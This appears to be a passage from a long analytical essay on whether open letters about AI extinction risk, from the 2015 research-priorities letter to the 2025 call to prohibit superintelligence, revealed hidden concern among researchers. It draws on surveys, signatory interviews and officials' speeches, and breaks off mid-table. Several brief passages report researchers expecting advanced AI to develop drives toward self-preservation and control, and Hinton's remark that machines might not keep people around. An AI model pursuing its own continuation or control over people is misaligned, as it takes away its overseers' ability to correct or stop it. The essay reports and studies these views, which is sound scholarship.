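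Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers optimistic about the field's potential, but people anxious about AI may be just as keen to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent before it began, in answer to a slightly altered version of the direct question. Nine out of ten of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and nobody knows how they would have answered.

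AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier labs, because those companies publish less and less in the venues it draws on. Some of these employees have contracts that restrict what they can say, and all of them could upset their employer by speaking. The theory of preference falsification predicts the widest gap between private and public views among these people, so the surveys are weakest for the group that matters most for testing the theory.

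Much of the silence among researchers elsewhere may simply have reflected greater concern about other things. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher may say 10 per cent when asked for a number but usually think about other problems, such as deepfakes. In the December 2024 survey, 83 per cent of respondents found it substantially or extremely concerning that AI could make it easier to spread false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

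### What they thought their colleagues believed

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have measured their own second-order beliefs. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in the field between May and June 2022. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a series of contested statements, then predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing among five bands from 0–20 to 80–100 per cent. The results cover 327 people who had each written at least two recent papers for the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of everyone who had.

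One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed. In the version published in 2023, Michael and colleagues report that respondents predicted, on average, that 37 per cent would agree.

The respondents were much less accurate about their colleagues' other views. They predicted that 47 per cent would say that bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 per cent did. They expected 53 per cent to want more use of insights from neighbouring sciences, but 82 per cent did. Pluralistic ignorance was common in NLP, but on average it didn't extend to the danger of catastrophe.

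The respondents thought the field was more pessimistic than it was. Eighty-seven per cent expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world, but on average they guessed that only 71 per cent would say so. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have been over-represented in public discussion, which is the opposite of what one would expect if pessimists were keeping quiet. But they also note that people who are unsure tend to guess closer to 50 per cent, which could produce the same error.

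The average guess can also be accurate when many individual guesses are wrong, as it was among the students in Hong Kong. A researcher who thought that hardly any of her colleagues took catastrophe seriously may have kept quiet for that reason, even if another researcher's overestimate offset her guess in the average.

The wording also limits what the result shows. A catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war need not cause extinction, and "plausible" can mean anything from one chance in a hundred to fairly likely. Some respondents objected that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. More than half of the sample lived in the United States, and three-quarters followed NLP discussions on Twitter, where they could see what colleagues were arguing about. People outside those conversations may have guessed their colleagues' views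 less accurately.

Officials and executives were not among those guessing researchers' views either. They meet few researchers, and the argument that open letters changed policy depends heavily on what they believe. The claim that they underestimated how many researchers feared extinction is inferred from how little those researchers said in public. The claim that researchers underestimated each other's concern about extinction specifically is inferred the same way, and the nearest measurement suggests the opposite.

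Knowing that colleagues are worried doesn't oblige anybody to say so, as the accountant in Chwe's story illustrates. Michael and colleagues made a similar observation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. NLP researchers were split on whether AGI should be a priority and had predicted the split almost exactly. The survey's organisers hoped that publishing the figures had shown researchers that their colleagues knew about the split too. By the summer of 2022, both their results and those of AI Impacts also included percentages on catastrophe, but the answers were anonymous, so nobody had to put their name to them.

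### Researchers who had not met the argument

Some researchers had no view on extinction risk to hide. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and received 111 replies. He asked how well they knew several terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. Many arguments for extinction risk rely on this idea. Sixty-three per cent of respondents, and 70 per cent of the academics among them, had never heard of the term or knew only the name. Twenty-one per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) A third of respondents had never heard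 of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably, or knew only the name.

Respondents who were familiar with ideas from AI safety tended to be more concerned about AI. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable, 15 per cent agreed that people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the relationships are mostly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts statistically for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature.

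If people were unconcerned mainly because they didn't know the argument, reading it should change their answers. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article on AI that did not discuss existential risk. Afterwards, agreement with the statements shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and they read for only a few minutes, so spending longer with the argument might still persuade people.

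Researchers can also be worried without knowing the vocabulary. Seventy-seven per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51 per cent expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But 43 per cent thought catastrophic risks overstated, and 42 per cent thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. The questionnaire collected no personal information, so they presumably meant it, in which case a letter could not have led them to voice a fear they didn't have. Field's survey came after the statements of 2023 had made the subject famous, so unfamiliarity was probably at least as common before them.

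### The mild letter of 2015

When researchers did raise the danger together, they chose their words cautiously, and the subject was not quite respectable. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they had polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people were concerned about superintelligent machines, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction.

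In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter about research priorities for AI. The letter is mostly optimistic. It raises the prospect of eradicating disease and poverty, and recommends research into how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its strongest statement about danger is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems appears only in a longer document attached to the letter, in a passage quoted from a Stanford University study.

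Some signatories had been much blunter on their own. The physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC a month earlier that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. They can't have signed to conceal opinions they had just given to journalists. The letter's mild wording let people with other views sign too. One signatory was Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent.

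The letter made work on AI safety more respectable. But because Hawking and LeCun could both sign it in good faith, readers could tell almost nothing from a signature about whether the person feared extinction. Less famous researchers who shared Hawking's fear could therefore sign without disclosing it.

### The pause letter

Eight years later the same institute published a letter with a specific demand. Dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to develop shared safety rules. The letter described the companies as in an "out-of-control race" and asked whether humanity should risk losing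 control of its civilisation. It also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a reader could agree with it for several unrelated reasons.

The institute prepared the letter much as the organiser did in the example of ten researchers. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), it approached researchers and people in the industry personally and had hundreds of signatures weeks before it published the letter. The paper puts the total at more than 50,000 within two months, but the list the institute eventually displayed had a little over 30,000 names.

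At first the institute did not check who was signing, and some of the early names were false. The list briefly included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and LeCun, who promptly said that he had not signed and did not agree. The institute then held back new names while it checked them. The pranks did little harm to the argument for a pause, but they made the list less useful as a source of common knowledge, because readers could not be sure that everyone listed had signed.

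Other researchers criticized the letter for focusing on the wrong danger. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, complained that it was full of hype. The letter had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. They replied that talk of powerful digital minds exaggerates what the systems can do and diverts attention from harm that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled their critique *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*.

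These critics sincerely thought the fear of extinction was mistaken, and said so at length under their own names. Their criticism also gave worried researchers a reason to keep quiet, since respected colleagues might accuse them of promoting science fiction or doing the companies' advertising for them. Some surely did keep quiet for that reason, while other researchers were silent because they agreed with Bender, and outsiders could not tell the two groups apart.

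### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories what they had meant by signing. They sent 143 e-mails, mainly to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to others at MIT, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The sample is small, and they wrote the study for a course, without peer review. Most participants also spoke under their own names, so their answers are themselves public statements. But the interviewees approved how the study represented them, and several made remarks unfavourable to the letter.

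Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that it was the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe any signatory expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

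They signed for the effect they expected the letter to have. Some wanted regulators to act, while others wanted the public to pay attention or hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought that the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". A cascade is supposed to begin this way, but no leading company paused. Baeza-Yates signed because the main signatories gave the letter a chance of making an impact. He was responding to other people's names, as a threshold model predicts, but his reason was that they made signing more useful, and he didn't say they made it safer.

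Struckman and Kupiec do not list relief at finally being able to speak among the signatories' motives. People may not volunteer that they used to be afraid, and a retired professor had little to fear. Still, if the letter had mainly let people voice opinions they had been hiding, at least a few signatories would probably have said so.

A large majority of them did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The majority worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry that content moderators in poorer countries were paid little and given too little psychological support. Much of this would have fitted into the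 reply by Bender and her co-authors, who were on the other side of the public argument.

A rough calculation shows how little such a signature reveals about whether a researcher is worried. Suppose the institute invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 360 think an AI catastrophe plausible, the same proportion as in the NLP survey, and that a quarter of those 360 sign, along with an eighth of the other 640. (Both rates are invented.) The list then has 90 worried signatories and 80 others, so the chance that a given signatory is worried is 53 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for everyone invited. Of the 830 people who don't sign, 270 are worried, or 33 per cent. Not signing is almost no evidence of a researcher's views on the risk, because a researcher can fear extinction and still think a six-month pause pointless or impossible to enforce.

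The signal becomes clearer if people who don't share the worry have less reason to sign. If only one in fifty of them signed, about 87 per cent of the signatories would be worried. The text would have to name extinction plainly, so that nobody could sign it out of concern about job losses, and leave out any demand that might put off people who were worried but disagreed about the remedy. The one-sentence statement that followed in May 2023 took this approach.

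## The one-sentence statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence signed by more than 350 researchers, executives and other public figures. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority worldwide, like work on pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies.

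According to the short preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. The organisers wanted to overcome that obstacle and to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took those risks seriously. They may have used "common knowledge" loosely, but Chwe's theory suggests the same aim for a public list of names. Because the organisers wrote this aim down in advance, it can be compared with what happened.

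### One claim and no demands

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the wording was meant to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers or about what to do. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

Two months earlier, the demand in the pause letter had kept some important people from signing it. *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, an Associated Press report published by Cheddar, notes that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign that letter and rejected its call for a voluntary pause. Executives from all three companies signed the one-sentence statement.

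A little arithmetic shows why an organiser might leave out even popular proposals. Suppose 350 people accept the sentence as it stands, and every demand added to it puts off 5 per cent of those still willing to sign. (The 5 per cent is invented.) After *k* demands, the number of signatories is

350 × 0.95^*k*

which gives about 332 after one demand, 210 after ten and 75 after thirty. Later demands would probably cost fewer names than this, because people who object to one kind of regulation tend to object to others and would already have left. But one refusal can also set off others, as it could among the ten researchers.

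The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments already prepare for without anyone finding it odd. It compares them as priorities and gives no probability of extinction. A person who thinks the chance is only 1 per cent can sign in good faith, since a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, roughly the number who died in the Second World War. A signature therefore means that the signatory considers the risk worth serious effort, even if he thinks extinction is unlikely.

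Many people encountered a stronger claim than the one the signatories had endorsed. The statement was about how much attention the risk should get, but headlines described how big the danger is. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on scale with nuclear war", and newspapers did the same, as in The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023).

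The Center also avoided the pause letter's problem with false names. It confirmed each signatory by e-mail or personal contact, so readers had better reason to trust that the people listed had agreed to sign. It collected the names privately. Roose reports that the organisers first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and that it then reached several major laboratories, where some employees signed.

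People joined one after another in private, and an engineer who heard that Hinton had signed could follow him at less risk. Hundreds of names were then made public on the same day, so no outsider saw the stage when there were only five. This resembles the confidential round of signatures in the example of ten researchers, although nothing suggests that the Center let people sign on condition that a minimum number of others did. The fame of the first few signatories may have reassured later ones in a similar way.

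### The names on the list and the names missing from it

The chief executives of three frontier labs signed the statement: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer also signed. The Spokesman-Review counted 38 signatories from Google DeepMind, about a tenth of the total.

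Many signatories came from outside the industry. The list includes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI; professors at Chinese universities; a former president of Estonia; the American congressman Ted Lieu; and the climate writer Bill McKibben. These signatories matter to the theory because a politician deciding whether a subject is safe to discuss publicly wants to know what other prominent people think, including those who don't work on AI.

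The Center's press release pointed out that leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, had not signed. Yann LeCun, who led AI research there and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was also missing from the list when it came out. By mentioning Meta, the Center drew attention to an absence that readers might have missed among so many names, and this could put pressure on people who would rather say nothing. But LeCun had publicly argued against fears of extinction for years, so his absence was not a sign that he was afraid to speak. It reminded anyone who checked the list that the field was divided.

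### Whether anyone was coming out

Hendrycks described the statement to the New York Times as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had previously expressed their concerns only in private. He said even people in AI commonly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers" (people who expect AI to end in disaster), when many more were privately concerned. He was claiming both that people kept quiet, which may or may not have been preference falsification, and that their colleagues underestimated how many of them there were, which is pluralistic ignorance.

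He gave the Associated Press a slightly different account the same day, saying that many of these people had been "silently speaking among each other". But people who discuss a worry with each other know that they share it. Both accounts can be true if the conversations took place in small circles whose members knew each other's views but underestimated how many others in the field shared them. A public list would then mainly serve to connect the circles, which is where a letter should make the most difference according to Chwe's theory.

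The earlier surveys support Hendrycks on the first point more than on the second. Concern was already common in 2022, but NLP researchers were right, on average, about how common it was. Hendrycks had talked to many of the signatories and probably knew things the surveys hadn't recorded. But he was also promoting the statement, which would get more press coverage as a revelation than as a summary of known opinions.

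The most famous signatories had already made their concerns public by the end of May. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and had asked for regulation. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helped promote the statement, told the Associated Press that people used to mock him for worrying about existential risk. He had evidently been speaking up already, but a quieter colleague might have wanted to avoid the same mockery. Krueger also said that some scientists hesitated because they did not want to seem to suggest that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". In Kuran's terms this is a reputational cost, although ridicule from colleagues is a much milder punishment than prison.

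The signatories most likely to have been revealing a concern they had hidden are company employees and executives who had said nothing about extinction before, though this cannot be confirmed from their signatures alone.

Hinton's case offers more evidence. He left Google in early May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. He soon did so at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he said that intelligent machines might keep people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". He wasn't sure there was a solution.

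If he could have spoken freely at Google, he would have had no need to leave. His resignation is therefore evidence that even one of the most honoured people in the field felt constrained by his job. He also fits Granovetter's model, in which people who have recently resigned tend to speak early. But his resignation doesn't show how long he had held these views, because he could have resigned and given the same reason whether he had been hiding his fear for ten years or had become frightened that spring.

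Four weeks later, dozens of Google DeepMind's staff and two Google executives who led its work on AI policy signed the statement without resigning. Speaking out may have become less risky in the meantime. But they were endorsing one sentence that their own chief executive had signed, whereas Hinton wanted to speak freely. The experiments on anti-immigrant donations suggest that when an opinion becomes safer to express, expressing it reveals less about the speaker. An engineer who signs a statement that her boss has also signed may be admitting a long-held fear or agreeing with management.

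### What officials did with the sentence

If the theory is right, officials will find it easier to talk about extinction after such a statement, and eventually easier to propose drastic measures to prevent it. But an official can quote the sentence, or discuss the danger in his own words, without adopting any policy he wasn't already planning.

In late March 2023, two months before the statement, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about a claim that everyone on earth would die without an indefinite pause on AI development. According to Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre thanked him for the drama before moving on.

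On 31 May, the day after the statement, another reporter asked whether the National Security Council took the warning seriously. Its spokesman, John Kirby, replied that the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office. He mentioned a recent meeting with technology executives and added, "we're taking this extremely seriously". The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023) records laughter at other points in the briefing but none during this exchange.

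The mood in the briefing room was more serious in May than in March, partly because the question was milder. In March, Doocy was playing for laughs, at one point asking Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that universal death did not sound good. As Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* explains, he was citing one man, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a worldwide moratorium on new large models. The reporter in May was citing a group of experts who had asked for nothing so specific. The official answer barely changed, since Jean-Pierre had also told Doocy that the administration was taking AI "very seriously".

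The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, reposted the statement on Twitter that week and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News reports that he acknowledged the public was probably concerned about existential risk and said he wanted people to be reassured. On 7 June, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023), he appeared to accept the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics but said he wanted to avoid scaremongering.

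On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated all 22 words of the statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She attributed them to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act, a law the Commission had already put forward, and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. She also announced that European AI start-ups could train their models on the EU's supercomputers, which might seem at odds with the warning taken literally.

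Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. He called losing control of AI one of the "most unlikely but extreme cases", noted that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of such risks. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", but he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said he would propose an expert panel to report on the state of the science.

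| | Use of the sentence | What the speaker said about the risk | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirby, 31 May | A reporter raised it | AI holds both promise and peril | Nothing new |
| Sunak, 30 May to 7 June | Reposted it | The government is looking carefully and does not want to scaremonger | Nothing new |
| von der Leyen, 13 September | Quoted it in full | The threats are real and the time to guide AI is short | Adopt the existing AI bill, create an expert panel, open supercomputers to start-ups |
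| Sunak, 26 October | Quoted it in full | Extreme outcomes are unlikely but would be very serious | Test models, create an expert panel, delay regulation |

The last row is the closest to the evidence that the theory needs, which is an official citing the statement as a reason to act. Sunak's reasoning depends on who had signed it. In Kuran's model some people count for more than others, and a prime minister who described himself as unashamedly optimistic about technology could not easily dismiss a warning from the companies building it as hostility to progress. But his policy was to test the models and learn more about them. None of these officials proposed slowing AI development or banning any of it. A head of government could now talk about extinction from AI, but the policies were still ones that most of the companies could accept.

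### What else happened that spring

The statement came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 was released in March 2023, followed by the pause letter and then Hinton's departure. In May, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation, and Altman testified to the Senate. A week before the statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI, similar to the one that monitors nuclear technology. Any of these events could have made an official more willing to discuss extinction.

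The public was also already alarmed. The Center's press release cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Such polls gave officials a reason to take the subject seriously regardless of what experts signed.

A comparison of official language before and after the statement measures the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Schematically,

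change = effect of the statement + effect of other events + existing trend

and the comparison gives only the total on the left. For the White House, the interval between the two briefings contains Hinton's resignation, the Senate hearing and the executives' visit, so the change from laughter to a straight answer says little about the statement in particular. A shorter interval leaves out more of the rival causes, although it also misses effects that take months to appear.

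The interval is much shorter in the British case, which doesn't favour the statement either. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the week before it came out. A forum post about the meeting, *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023), shows that the talks touched on existential threats, although a commenter objected on 25 May that the headline's quotation marks wrongly suggested that Sunak himself had used the phrase. So the British government was discussing the subject with the companies at least five days before the 22-word statement was published. After that, Sunak addressed the danger publicly, first in a few lines and later in a speech.

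Two leaders repeated the statement's unusual wording and attributed it to experts, so they got it from the statement, directly or through their speechwriters. It is harder to say whether their speeches would have mentioned extinction without the statement, because a speechwriter could have quoted Hinton, who put things more vividly. Drafts of the speeches, or testimony from the people who wrote them, would help to settle this.

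Before-and-after comparisons are more useful for showing what did not happen. If a statement alone could make a slowdown respectable among heads of government, some sign of this should have appeared in these speeches by the autumn, especially since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other developments would have helped. Neither speech contains any such sign, but a comparison ending in October 2023 can't rule out that the statement was a necessary step towards a later change.

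In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' typical estimate of the danger stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, while the public conversation changed enormously. This fits Kuran's model, but it would also have happened if researchers had always been willing to talk and journalists had only then started calling them.

### Hype, capture and distraction

Critics doubted the signatories' motives from the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, calling the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the companies to a man in a brawl who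 shouts at his friends to hold him back. On this view, executives who warn that their products might end the world are mostly boasting about how powerful those products are.

This objection reverses the theory of preference falsification, because Baker and Rushkoff suspect executives of expressing an opinion that benefits them rather than hiding one that would harm them. By signing, an executive could gain a reputation for power and responsibility without committing to anything, so his signature is weak evidence of what he believed.

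The charge works less well against the rest of the list. Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter, does not sell chatbots, and neither does a retired professor of electrical engineering. Hinton had just given up his position at one of the companies that stood to benefit. Meta was also promoting itself as an AI company and could have had the same free advertising, but its leaders did not sign. Rushkoff conceded in an e-mail to Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well. So the list includes people who risked little by signing and some who may have risked a lot, and readers can't tell from it which are which. Awkwardly, Sunak's argument relied on the developers' warnings, which the critics had most reason to discount.

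A related suspicion is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the regulation that suits it. Altman had supported requiring companies to get a government licence before building the most advanced models. A large company can afford lawyers and safety audits more easily than a new competitor, so this requirement might protect OpenAI from rivals. Fear of extinction would help win support for it.

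The statement does not propose a licence, though, and many of its signatories would have gained nothing from one. Sunak declined to regulate for the time being, and von der Leyen backed a law that predated the statement. If the companies were using the statement to get protective licensing from these two leaders, they failed. They may still have been seeking influence, but they had better means than an open letter. Within a month their chief executives had met the American president and the British prime minister, and STV News reports that Sunak's meeting covered what type of regulation there should be.

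Other critics thought the statement would do harm even if every signatory was sincere, because talk of extinction draws attention away from damage that AI is already doing. Baker listed biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and energy use. Emily Bender, who had made a similar complaint about the pause letter, compared the executives to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, who dress up as monsters to hide what they are really doing. She wanted people to expose them, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

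Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to consider only present harms and also reckless to ignore them, and that society could manage both present and future harms. Whether it can depends partly on attention, which is limited. A minister has time for only so many meetings about AI, and time given to one danger may leave less for another. But a frightening headline could also interest people in the subject, and they might then learn about the other dangers.

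The speeches that quoted the sentence are a modest test of whether talk of extinction pushed out other concerns. Von der Leyen raised disinformation and threats to privacy just before she turned to AI, and pressed for quick adoption of a law that deals largely with ordinary harms. Sunak warned of fraud, cyber-attacks and child sexual abuse, and his institute was to examine bias and misinformation as well as the most extreme risks. Extinction did not displace these subjects. But the Distributed AI Research Institute had also asked for action against exploitative labour practices, and neither leader mentioned how AI companies treat the workers who label their data. They might have left this out anyway, since such speeches had rarely mentioned it before. Two speeches are also not evidence of how officials divided their time or money afterwards.

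### The price of leaving out the remedy

The Columbia Journalism Review observed that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Their remarks at the time support this. Bengio, one of the first two names on the list, told the Associated Press that he was mainly concerned about people using AI to destabilise democracies, launch cyber-attacks and spread disinformation. Krueger said he wasn't wedded to any particular kind of risk. Altman wanted licences and an international agency, while Hinton doubted that a solution existed. The British government quoted the same sentence but wanted neither licences nor an agency for the moment.

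The wording therefore attracted a wide range of signatories by committing them to little. After 30 May everyone in the field could know that Hassabis and Russell both took extinction seriously, and know that everyone else knew. But nobody could tell from the list whether either man would support a pause, a licence or a treaty. A politician who wanted to propose a ban now had a respectable reason to raise the subject, but she didn't know how many signatories would defend her when reporters asked about the ban. Another politician could quote the sentence and decline to regulate without contradicting anyone who had signed it, and this flexibility is partly why the sentence spread so widely.

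The trade need not be bad, because signatories can use a short text to establish that a problem exists and a later one to ask for action. John Mecklin, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the warnings would be useful if they got governments to begin creating ways of managing AI. In his own magazine, however, Goudarzi (2023) introduced the statement on the day of publication as "yet another warning". A vague statement loses value if its readers treat it as the end of the matter, or if organisers keep publishing similar ones until people stop paying attention.

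Meanwhile, the laboratories kept developing AI. On the day the statement was published, Roose remarked that many of the worried industry leaders were racing to build the same technology faster than their competitors. In July 2023 Elon Musk launched another competitor, xAI. Two of its co-founders are among the statement's signatories, and TIME's article *Dan Hendrycks* reports that xAI named the statement's organiser as its safety adviser.

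Critics took this as proof that the signatures were insincere. They may have been, but a sincere executive might behave the same way. If each of three companies would slow down only alongside the other two, they are in an assurance game, and all three may keep racing even though they dislike it. An executive might also believe that his company is more careful than its rivals, and that dropping out would leave the work to worse people. That belief is convenient, which is a reason to doubt it but doesn't make it false.

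In such a game the statement should have helped a little, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei each now knew that the other two had publicly called the risk a global priority. It did not help enough, perhaps because the three chief executives, like Chwe's four researchers in a square, still could not be sure what the others would do. None of them had said that he would slow down if the other two did.

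## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep control of it, as well as "strong public buy-in".

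The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Like the 2023 effort, the statement is meant to create common knowledge, this time of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence" rather than how many experts take the danger seriously.

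Fewer people sign a letter that names a policy, as the pause letter had shown. But a legislator who proposes a ban can then point to people who have already asked for one.

### Who signed and who did not

The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatories on the day of the launch. The blogger thezvi counted 32,214 soon afterwards in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

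Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as they had in 2023. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan signed too. SiliconANGLE (2025) counted half a dozen former members of Congress and three members of the European Parliament. Most of the political figures who signed had left office, as Granovetter's model would predict, since they have less to lose.

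The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement but not this one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, none from the companies' leadership. Google DeepMind alone had supplied 38 names in 2023. Nobody at Meta or xAI signed the 2025 statement. Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Z.ai was the only chief executive to sign among the eight companies the institute checked.

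The fifteen employees signed a call to forbid something their employers were trying to build, without the protection of their bosses' signatures. Their signatures are therefore better evidence of conviction than most of the company signatures of 2023. As with the pause letter, we can infer much less from the absence of their colleagues' names.

The chief executives' absence is harder to square with the idea that they race only because their rivals do, because a company in an assurance game should welcome a rule that binds everyone. According to a House of Lords speech recorded in Hansard (2026), Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Such a conditional promise was missing in 2023. He may have doubted that a prohibition would bind everyone, or preferred a pause he could help design.

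### The poll

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. These were their views on "superhuman AI":

| Position | Share |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
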